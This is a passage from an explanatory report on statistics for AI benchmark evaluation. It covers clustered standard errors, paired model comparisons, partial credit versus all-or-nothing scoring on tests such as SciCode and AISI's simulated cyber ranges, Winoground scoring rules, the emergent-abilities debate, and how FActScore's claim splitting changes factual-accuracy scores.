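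These larger standard errors apply to estimates of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, the variance has no Var(x) term and equals E[σ²]/(nK), which shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows.

Evaluators can also remove most of the randomness in a model's word choices by lowering its temperature setting. Miller advises against this if the only aim is to reduce the error. In his true-or-false example, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from asking each question once at the normal temperature. In another of his examples, lowering the temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

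### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the differences. If both models find the same questions hard, much of the shared difficulty cancels out. For two models whose scores have a correlation r, the squared standard error of the gap is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

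The clustered version uses the same formula as before, with differences in place of scores. Clustering matters when comparing the earlier pair of models on 100 tasks with five checks each. Model A failed one check in each of 40 tasks, and model B failed all five checks in each of 12 tasks. Suppose the two models had no failed tasks in common.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
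| Checks, treated as independent | A ahead by 4 points | 2.0 | A ahead by 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Checks, clustered by task | A ahead by 4 points | 3.7 | from B ahead by 3.2 to A ahead by 11.2 |
| Tasks passed in full | B ahead by 28 points | 6.7 | B ahead by 15 to 41 |

A's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level (the interval excludes zero) when the checks are treated as independent, but not when the standard errors are clustered. B's lead on complete tasks is clear even though its standard error is the largest in the table.

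On *DiagnosticIQ*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pooled accuracy, at 77.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.6%. De Silva and colleagues compared the two with a paired test. When they treated questions as independent, the p-value was 0.15, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time if the models were equally good. When they used one average per rule, the p-value rose to 0.51. The lead was inconclusive even before they accounted for clustering.

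Testing by rule made more difference to the comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers had also calculated Elo ratings, which score models by their wins and losses against each other on individual questions. They found the intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the ratings on many random resamples of the questions. Opus 4.6's interval was entirely above GPT-5.4's, but when the researchers tested by rule instead of by question, they found no significant difference between any pair of the four closest models.

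Pairing recovered some of the lost precision. The intervals by rule imply standard errors of about 2 points each for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two models' results were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The paired test implies a smaller standard error, about 1.3 points, because the models tended to do well on the same rules.

A bootstrap can account for clusters by resampling them whole, so that all the answers to a question, or all the questions on a passage, are drawn or left out together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that does this. Like the clustered formula, this method needs the score on every item. When Chandrahas compared nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, only the overall accuracies were public, so the analysis had to treat the questions as independent.

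Clustering also means that a test needs more questions to detect a given gap. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions, if the per-question difference in their scores has a variance of 1/9. With five checks per task and a design effect of 3 for those differences, detecting the same gap would take about 2,900 checks spread over 580 tasks.

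### Choosing the level of clustering

Data often have several layers of grouping. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reproduces a comment in which Ted Sanders of OpenAI imagines a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers per question. He observes that even the "sample size" is ambiguous, because it could be 3, 150 or 1,500.

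It may seem natural to cluster by any grouping whose scores are correlated. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the data alone can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how the researcher obtained the sample and what population it represents. If the researcher first sampled some clusters from a larger population and then sampled items within them, the clusters that were left out are a source of uncertainty, and the standard error should allow for it. If the researcher sampled items at random from the whole population, it shouldn't, even if clustering would change the result. (In experiments, it also matters whether researchers assigned treatments to whole clusters. This doesn't arise when both models answer every question.)

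The economists illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment helps everyone in half the clusters and harms everyone in the other half. They drew 1% of the people at random, so every cluster was in the sample, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect about 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were much too wide because they allowed for missing clusters when none were missing.

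Evaluators usually choose a reading test's passages from many possible ones and want to know how well a model reads in general, so clustering by passage is appropriate. In other tests, a program fills different names and numbers into a fixed set of question templates. The templates are then the sample, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model performs on other kinds of question should cluster by template.

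Suppose a coding benchmark contains 500 bugs from 12 software projects. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model fixes bugs in software generally should cluster standard errors by project, because the 12 projects are only a sample. A company that owns those 12 projects and drew the bugs at random from all of them can treat the bugs as independent, even if some projects are much harder than others, because it isn't generalizing to other projects.

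The same test can therefore need different standard errors for different claims. De Silva and colleagues clustered by rule, which suits a claim about new rules for the same 16 types of equipment. But they mention a full taxonomy of more than 800 types. For a claim about industrial equipment in general, the 16 types would be the sample, and 58% of the questions are about one of them, air handling units.

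Abadie and colleagues object to the common advice to use the largest clusters available to be safe, because clusters larger than the sampling design calls for can make the standard error needlessly large, even in big samples. Using larger clusters also means having fewer of them, which makes the formula less reliable. The advice has some basis, since clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation inside a cluster. Clustering by passage, for example, also accounts for repeated answers to each question on that passage.

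### Few clusters and small tests

The clustered formula uses the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters vary, so it needs a reasonable number of them. If all the items belong to one cluster, their deviations from the average add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. With a dozen clusters, the estimate is less biased but still too small on average, and it varies a lot from sample to sample. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on it may show significant differences far more often than they should.

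Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least about 50 clusters. In their study, the clusters are language models, and they put the false-positive rate for panels of 11 to 20 models at 8% to 12% rather than the intended 5%.

Two simple corrections help somewhat. Standard software multiplies the variance of an average by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. With 12 clusters, this raises the standard error by about 4%. Analysts usually also replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution, which is 2.20 for 12 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. To compare two models, this method assumes they are equally good and, for each cluster, randomly keeps or reverses the signs of all the differences together. The analyst repeats this many times and checks how often the artificial data produce a result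 as extreme as the real one.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable on small tests even when the questions aren't clustered. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual 1.96 multiplier for 95% intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions with known true accuracies. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

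The failure is clearest when a model gets a perfect score. On a 15-question mathematics competition, the ordinary standard error would then be zero, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the observed one, and keeping every accuracy that is compatible with the result, which gives a range of about 80% to 100%. This method worked well in the simulations with independent questions, but it doesn't account for clusters.

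Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's formula for clustered questions also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. They propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and reweights them using the data. It uses the beta-binomial model described earlier, whose two unknowns are the overall accuracy θ and a number d that controls how much clusters differ. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1).

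The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions. For each pair, it calculates the probability of the observed number of correct answers in each cluster, and multiplies these probabilities to get a weight. It then resamples the 10,000 values of θ in proportion to the weights, and the middle 95% of the resampled values form the interval. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. This was the only method in the simulations that had close to the right coverage at every sample size.

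The simulations favoured the method, however, because they generated the data from the same model that it assumes. The method still did well when the researchers drew the true accuracies from a different distribution, but they did not vary the distribution of d. The starting distribution for d puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59 and gives less than one chance in 10,000 to a correlation as low as the 0.09 implied by RACE-H. With hundreds of clusters the data would outweigh that assumption, but on a small test with weakly related questions the intervals would probably be too wide.

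Miller's method requires no assumptions about the form of the correlation within clusters and can be computed with just a formula. He argues that the central limit theorem is enough for any test with many questions, and that bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual methods work well on tests with thousands of examples. But they object that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, so they consider it safer to use methods that work at any size.

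A clustered sample is large only if it has many clusters. DROP, MGSM and RACE-H each have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, so the simpler formula should be adequate for all three. A coding benchmark with 10,000 checks on bugs from 12 repositories is still a small test for claims about software in general.

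## Tasks with several parts: partial credit or all-or-nothing

Many capability tests mark the parts of a task separately, so evaluators can publish a score for the parts, a score for whole tasks, or both. IFEval, a common test of whether language models follow instructions, has 541 prompts. A prompt may contain several instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or writing only in lower case. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the test, reports both instruction-level accuracy, the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction.

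Each figure also has a strict and a loose version. The strict version can fail a good response over a detail, such as the asterisks that mark bold type around a required closing line. For the loose version, the program also checks edited copies of the response, such as copies without the formatting marks or the first line, and counts an instruction as followed if any copy passes. Loose prompt-level accuracy therefore applies any-success scoring to the copies and then all-or-nothing scoring to the instructions. The loose version sometimes passes bad responses, because removing the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

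Papers that use IFEval don't all report the same figure. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only strict prompt-level accuracy. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) averages all four figures, which gives its 7-billion-parameter model a score of 48.5. Strict prompt-level accuracy is normally the lowest of the four, so anyone who compares that average with another model's prompt-level score will probably overrate InternLM2. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, gives accuracy at both levels but counts a response in the wrong language as a failure even if it meets every explicit instruction, so its verdicts can differ from those of the original test.

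### When a check is faulty

*SciCode* (2024) tests whether models can write code for research problems in the natural sciences and mathematics. Each main problem has several subproblems, with a median of three and a maximum of 15, and a model solves the main problem only if its code passes the tests for all of them. By July 2026, the leading models were scoring between 56% and 60% on subproblems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score as the model it replaced.

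In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced much of this plateau to errors in the test. They worked through all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could make a correct solution fail. For example, one problem requires splitting a matrix into two factors. Flipping certain signs in both factors leaves their product unchanged, so two answers are valid, but the tests accepted only one.

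These defects affected 54% of the subproblems and 91% of the main problems, since a main problem is affected if any of its subproblems is defective. If every defect had caused every solution to fail, no model could have scored above 46% on subproblems or 9% on main problems. Most models scored higher, so some solutions must have passed despite the defects.

Hu and colleagues corrected the defects, dropped one problem that had no unique answer, and ran twelve models on both versions of the test. The table below shows results for five of the models. The last column comes from converting the percentages back into counts of the 287 subproblems and 64 main problems.

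| Model | Original: subproblems | Original: main problems | Corrected: subproblems | Corrected: main problems | Where failures fall on the corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 23.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 5 failures in 5 problems |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 8 failures in 8 problems |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 20.3% | 95.1% | 90.6% | 14 failures in 6 problems |
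| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 25.0% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 22 failures in 14 problems |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 23.4% | 89.5% | 81.2% | 30 failures in 12 problems |

Across all twelve models, the corrections added 29 to 40 points to the subproblem scores and 53 to 70 points to the main-problem scores. The best models had failed about three quarters of the main research coding problems on the original test, mostly because of errors in the test.

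Some of the gain could still come from questions becoming easier, because many corrections add information to the prompt. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs. For four models, they traced each of the 164 newly passed subproblems to a documented correction. This links the gains to the corrections, but some corrections may also have given the models hints.

The corrected scores include two real cases of the reversal described earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed fewer subproblems than GPT-5.5 but more main problems, because each of the eight subproblems it failed was in a different main problem. Fable 5 failed more subproblems than Opus 4.8 but fewer main problems. Both reversals depend on two main problems out of 64 in single runs, so they don't establish which model is better.

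The gap between levels is larger on a harder version of the test, which leaves out the scientific background that experts wrote for each problem. Without it, GPT-5.5 passes 82.6% of subproblems and Gemini 3.5 Flash passes 80.5%, but GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points on main problems, 65.6% to 51.6%. GPT-5.5's 50 failed subproblems fall in 22 main problems, while Gemini's 56 fall in 31.

### Credit for unfinished work

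A faulty check does less damage under partial credit, since the model loses only the points for that check. But partial credit also counts work that may be useless until someone finishes it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to account for both effects in *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with 175 office tasks, each divided into checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one task, the agent has to download a database program's source code, build the program and start it as a server. An agent that only downloads the code passes a checkpoint, even though the server isn't running.

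Besides the share of tasks completed, Xu and colleagues report a partial completion score. For each task it is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns all of a task's points scores 100% on that task. One that earns only some of them scores half the percentage it earned, so 90% of the points gives a score of 45%. The published score therefore mixes partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring. An agent can score 20% overall by completing a fifth of its tasks and earning nothing on the others, or by earning 40% of the points on every task and completing none.

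The share of points earned is twice the published score, minus the completion rate. The results below are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Tasks completed | Published score | Points earned | Points earned on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 24.8% | 18% |

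Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 3.5 times as many tasks as GPT-4o but earned only about twice as many points. The last column shows how close the unfinished tasks were to completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6's incomplete answers to the business-school cases described earlier still met about 77% of the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unfinished office tasks earned about a quarter of their points, so most needed much more than a small repair.

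Some evaluators use a pass mark instead. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 60% of the task's score. Unlike an all-or-nothing score, this kind of pass rate can be higher than the average partial credit. For example, an agent that earned exactly 60% on every task would have a pass rate of 100% without completing any of them.

### Steps in a simulated cyber attack

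The parts of a task often have to happen in order, so an agent that fails one step can't attempt the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such tasks to test whether models can attack a computer network without human help. One of its simulated networks, called cyber ranges, is "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to overcome. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

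In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview led 69% to 50% when scored on steps, and 30% to zero when scored on completed attacks.

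Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

For a defender, a completed attack is far worse than one that stops halfway, which favours counting completions. But a completion rate from ten runs is very imprecise. With three successes, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance. Step counts use information from every run, including those that failed.

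Step counts can understate a model's ability, because one difficult step can keep it from reaching later steps it could complete. A model that stops at step 12 is credited with 11 steps whether the 20 after it would have been easy or impossible for it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the step curve doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

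The completion rate can mislead in the same way. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes first. Its completion rate of zero therefore provided no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished this range in three of ten attempts.

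In the most recent results, from a harder range with stronger security, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is therefore 100% of completed runs or 92% of runs started.

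These figures show a large change in what OpenAI's models can do, but readers can't tell from a completion rate of zero whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed near the beginning or one step from the end. The test also made the attack easier in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

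### Winoground and the group score

Unlike the tests so far, in which each part is a piece of work, Winoground groups simple comparisons to rule out lucky or superficial answers. It has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The captions might be "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". A model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four ratings per item.

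*Winoground* (2022) defines three all-or-nothing scores. An item passes the text score if, for each image, the model rates the correct caption above the wrong one. It passes the image score if, for each caption, the model rates the correct image above the wrong one. It passes the group score only if it passes both of the others, which means the model must rate both correct pairings above both wrong ones.

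If the four ratings are random, a model passes the text score a quarter of the time, and likewise the image score. For the group score, the two correct pairings must take the top two places among the four ratings. There are six equally likely ways to fill those places, so chance is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. (It would be 1 in 16 if the model settled the four comparisons with four separate coin tosses. Here the comparisons share ratings, so they aren't independent.)

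Well-known models have scored below even this low baseline. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), the image-and-text model CLIP got a group score of 8.75%. Its text score of 31.25% was above chance for choosing captions, but its image score of 11% was below chance for choosing images.

A model can fall below chance without understanding less than a random guesser. Suppose it gives these ratings:

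| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. The model scores the correct caption higher for each image, so the item passes the text score. But it scores image 1 higher than image 2 for both captions, perhaps because image 1 is clearer, so the item fails the image score and therefore the group score.

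*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score understates what such models can do. It proposes that an item should pass if the two correct image-caption pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. In the example, the totals are 0.54 and 0.50, so the item passes. A general preference for one image adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out.

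This part of their method regroups the same ratings and requires no new answers from the model. The change in the results is very large:

| Model on Winoground | Group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| Random ratings | 16.7% | 50% |

Much of the increase comes from the higher chance baseline, shown in the bottom row. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, so a model with random ratings gets half of the items right. SigLIP-B16, another image-and-text model, rose from 10% to 67%, which took it from six points below chance to 17 points above it. One way to adjust for chance is to measure how far a score has moved from the baseline towards 100%. On this scale, SigLIP-B16 rises from −8% to 34%, and GPT-4.1 from 64% to 83%. The new rule does reveal ability that the group score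 missed, since 67% on 400 items is almost seven standard errors above guessing, but the improvement is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result to beat the estimated human performance of 85.5%. That comparison isn't fair, because the human figure is a group score and GPT-4.1's is a matching score. Any item that passes under the group score also passes under the matching score, so switching the human figure to a matching score could not lower it. On the group score, GPT-4.1 was almost 16 points behind the human estimate.

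They defend the comparison on the grounds that matching results can be turned into group-score results. They can choose the likelier pairing for each item, then train the model on those pairings until it rates both members of each chosen pair above the alternatives. Every item whose chosen pairing was correct then passes under the group score. But the model has now trained on the test items, although without the correct answers. The same procedure raises a random guesser's expected group score from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2, so a higher group score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had hidden understanding.

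Matching also uses the fact that exactly one caption belongs to each image, which the original test doesn't use. When Zhu and colleagues removed the groups and matched all the images with all the captions at once, SigLIP-B16 scored 44.4%. This is far above random assignment among hundreds of captions, but a model could get about 50% by recognizing which two captions go with a pair of images and then guessing between them. The score therefore adds little evidence that SigLIP-B16 understands word order.

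The matching rule suits someone who wants to know whether a model's ratings contain any information about who is chasing whom. The image score is more relevant to a search engine that has to choose one image for a caption, because rating the wrong image higher would produce a wrong result. In Zhu and colleagues' main method, repeatedly training the model on its own most confident pairings raised SigLIP-B16's score from 67% to 72.5%. The comparison is fair because both figures use the matching rule.

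### The dispute over emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring is also central to a dispute about how AI systems improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could train a larger model and find that it had unexpectedly gained a dangerous skill.

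Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In their arithmetic example, described earlier, the jump disappeared when partial credit replaced exact-match scoring, which requires every digit to be right.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model gives only one short answer. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed more broadly that any score with a sharp threshold can create an apparent jump. A model might gradually put more probability on the correct option, but its accuracy on that question changes only when that option becomes the most probable.

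*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. It compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. As well as accuracy, it used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. All three measures began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level.

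This is good evidence that right-or-wrong marking doesn't cause the threshold in those tests. It doesn't refute the explanation for long arithmetic answers, which involve a different scoring problem. It also doesn't fully support the original claim, because an ability that begins to improve at a known level of loss is partly predictable.

More recent work has looked for sudden changes with measures that can't create them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models trained from different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into separate groups of better and worse performers. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, the researchers measured each model's error on the worst token in the answer, and the groups remained. This measure is a close continuous counterpart to exact match, since one bad token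 makes the whole answer wrong.

If models of the same size can either learn a skill or miss it, a graph with one model per size may show a jump that depends partly on luck. The average over many training runs could still rise smoothly as more of the runs succeeded. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. Testing for the same thing in the largest models is harder because training many copies of them would be extremely expensive.

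Exact-match scoring made some gradual improvements look sudden, but some changes are still abrupt without it. Part of the remaining disagreement is over definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what a score indicates about mastery of the task, as well as on the score's mathematical form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

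The cyber ranges show how the choice of score affects whether a new ability can be anticipated. Before April 2026, every model had a completion rate of zero on "The Last Ones", so that score gave no warning that a complete attack was near. Opus 4.6, however, had already completed about half the steps. Step counts couldn't be used to predict when a model would finish, but they did distinguish models that were making progress from models that couldn't start.

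## Factual accuracy: counting claims or counting answers

A coding problem or a cyber range has a fixed number of parts, so every model is scored out of the same total, but the number of claims in a long written answer varies. One model may make 20 claims in a biography and another 60, and the evaluator has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. The evaluator can then report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim.

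### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known claim-level measure. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model under test writes a biography, and a program splits it into sentences. A second language model breaks each sentence into short claims. For each claim, the program retrieves passages from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and a checking model judges whether they support it. The biography's FActScore is the percentage of its claims that the passages support, and the tested model's score is the average over its biographies.

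The result measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are correct, and ignores what the text leaves out. A biography with only two safe facts could score 100%, so FActScore penalizes very short texts.

### What counts as one claim

An atomic claim is one that can't usefully be divided any further. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The score for that sentence depends on the split:

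| Claims taken from the sentence | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was a mathematician and philosopher; he was French; he was a food critic | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was French; he was a food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |

A claim with several parts is scored all-or-nothing. The first split puts a false part in each claim, so the true parts earn nothing.

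The last split looks like the natural stopping point, and Wanner and colleagues give a principled reason for it. They follow the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. Following a tradition in linguistics that began with Donald Davidson, they also treat events as things, so "She graduated in Paris in 1950" becomes one claim about where the graduation happened and another about when.

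Even this rule leaves open how finely to split a sentence. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on a sentence giving the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, and none separated the date into day, month and year. If a biography gets only the year wrong, a scorer can correctly count one false claim out of one or one out of three, depending on whether they split the date.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also change whether its content is true. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, so the sentence "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false. If a program splits it into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", both claims are true and the sentence scores 100%.

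### The same biographies, split six ways

To measure how much the split matters, Wanner and colleagues used existing biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models. They changed only the splitting method, keeping the texts and the checking model fixed. Five methods prompt a language model with instructions and examples. The sixth, PredPatt, extracts claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and a language model then rewrites them as readable English. The figures below are averages over the 12 models.

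| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that match the original sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's original prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
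| Prompt with examples based on Russell and Davidson | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The scores span 11 points, mostly because of PredPatt. The five prompting methods are within 2.3 points of one another, and the coarsest and finest have the same score even though one produces more than twice as many claims. Finer splitting therefore didn't reliably raise the score here, although it does in the Babbage example. One possible reason is that finer splitting also increases the number of false claims.

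PredPatt sometimes invented claims. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim that rights are civil, which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. The measuring method therefore caused some of the unsupported claims, although the usual practice is to attribute them all to the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This filter raises PredPatt's average to 27.6%, still about ten points below the average with FActScore's original prompt, so invented claims explain little of the gap.

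The order of the models was fairly stable. GPT-4 came first under all five prompting methods and third under PredPatt. However, changing the language model that splits answers into claims may have changed which model came first. Min and colleagues had scored ChatGPT at 60.4% and GPT-4 at 59.9%. Wanner and colleagues used the same prompt with a cheaper splitting model and got 52.2% for ChatGPT and 55.9% for GPT-4. The two studies may also have handled refusals to write a biography differently, so the splitting model may not be the cause.

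Wanner and colleagues prefer the method based on Russell and Davidson because it yields the most claims supported by the original sentence, and they reason that more claims make it easier to locate an error. But repetition can also raise that count. They found that two of the prompts produced repetitive claims from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, with several restating an earlier claim and adding a detail. If the shared part of such claims is wrong, one error counts several times.

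### When splitting makes checking harder

A short claim can lose the context needed to judge it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured this problem on a related task, in which a model decides whether a set of documents supports a claim. In one condition, the model judged the claim directly. In another, it split the claim into up to six parts (who, what, when, where, why and how), looked for evidence on each, and combined the results into a verdict.

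In tests of three small open models on four datasets, splitting lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations. The largest fall was 27.6 points, from 88.7% to 61.1%, for Gemma2-9B on FEVER, a dataset of short claims that a single passage can usually settle. In the other two combinations, accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.4 points.

Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid template rather than splitting in general. Evidence about the right person and evidence about the right date may come from documents that describe different events, much as in the Curie example. To address this, they check the extracted evidence once more against the full claim. This brought Gemma2-9B back up to 78.7% on FEVER and recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations.

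A model can correctly answer that the documents support a claim while citing a passage that doesn't establish it, and accuracy doesn't capture this error. Dey and Collomosse used another AI model to test whether the cited evidence implied the claim. In nine of the 12 combinations, splitting raised the share of "supported" verdicts that passed this test. For Llama3.1-8B on one dataset, the share rose from 29.7% to 72.5% while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 51.4%.

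These losses come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and a fixed six-part template, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a stronger grader would lose on FActScore's freer splits. But any method that checks claims in isolation risks losing context. Dey and Collomosse cite a 2025 paper by Wanner and others that describes the same conflict between making a claim small enough to isolate an error and keeping enough context for it to make sense by itself.

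### Raising precision with easy claims

Adding safe statements to an answer raises its claim-level precision. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and four are false, for a precision of 80%. If the model adds 20 trivial truths, such as that a scientist was born and went to school, precision rises to 90%. If it instead restates each of the 16 true claims, precision rises to 89%. Either way, the reader still gets four false claims and learns nothing new from the additions.

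A penalty for short texts doesn't stop padding from raising the score, because padding makes the text longer. Merging repeated claims and leaving out those that don't help answer the question works better. Counting whole answers also helps. Padding doesn't change whether an answer contains an error, so the share of answers with at least one false claim stays the same.

That share has the opposite weakness. A long, useful answer has more chances to include an error than a short one, so a model can improve its score by saying less. An evaluator can detect both problems by also publishing the number of correct claims per answer.

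### GPT-5: a 65% cut or a 78% cut

OpenAI published all three figures when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, covers two main versions: gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers and replaced the o3 model, and gpt-5-main, which is faster and replaced GPT-4o. The factual accuracy test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web. An AI grader, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for errors.

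The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's published values. The last is calculated from them, assuming that the rate of incorrect claims is pooled over all responses.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
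| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
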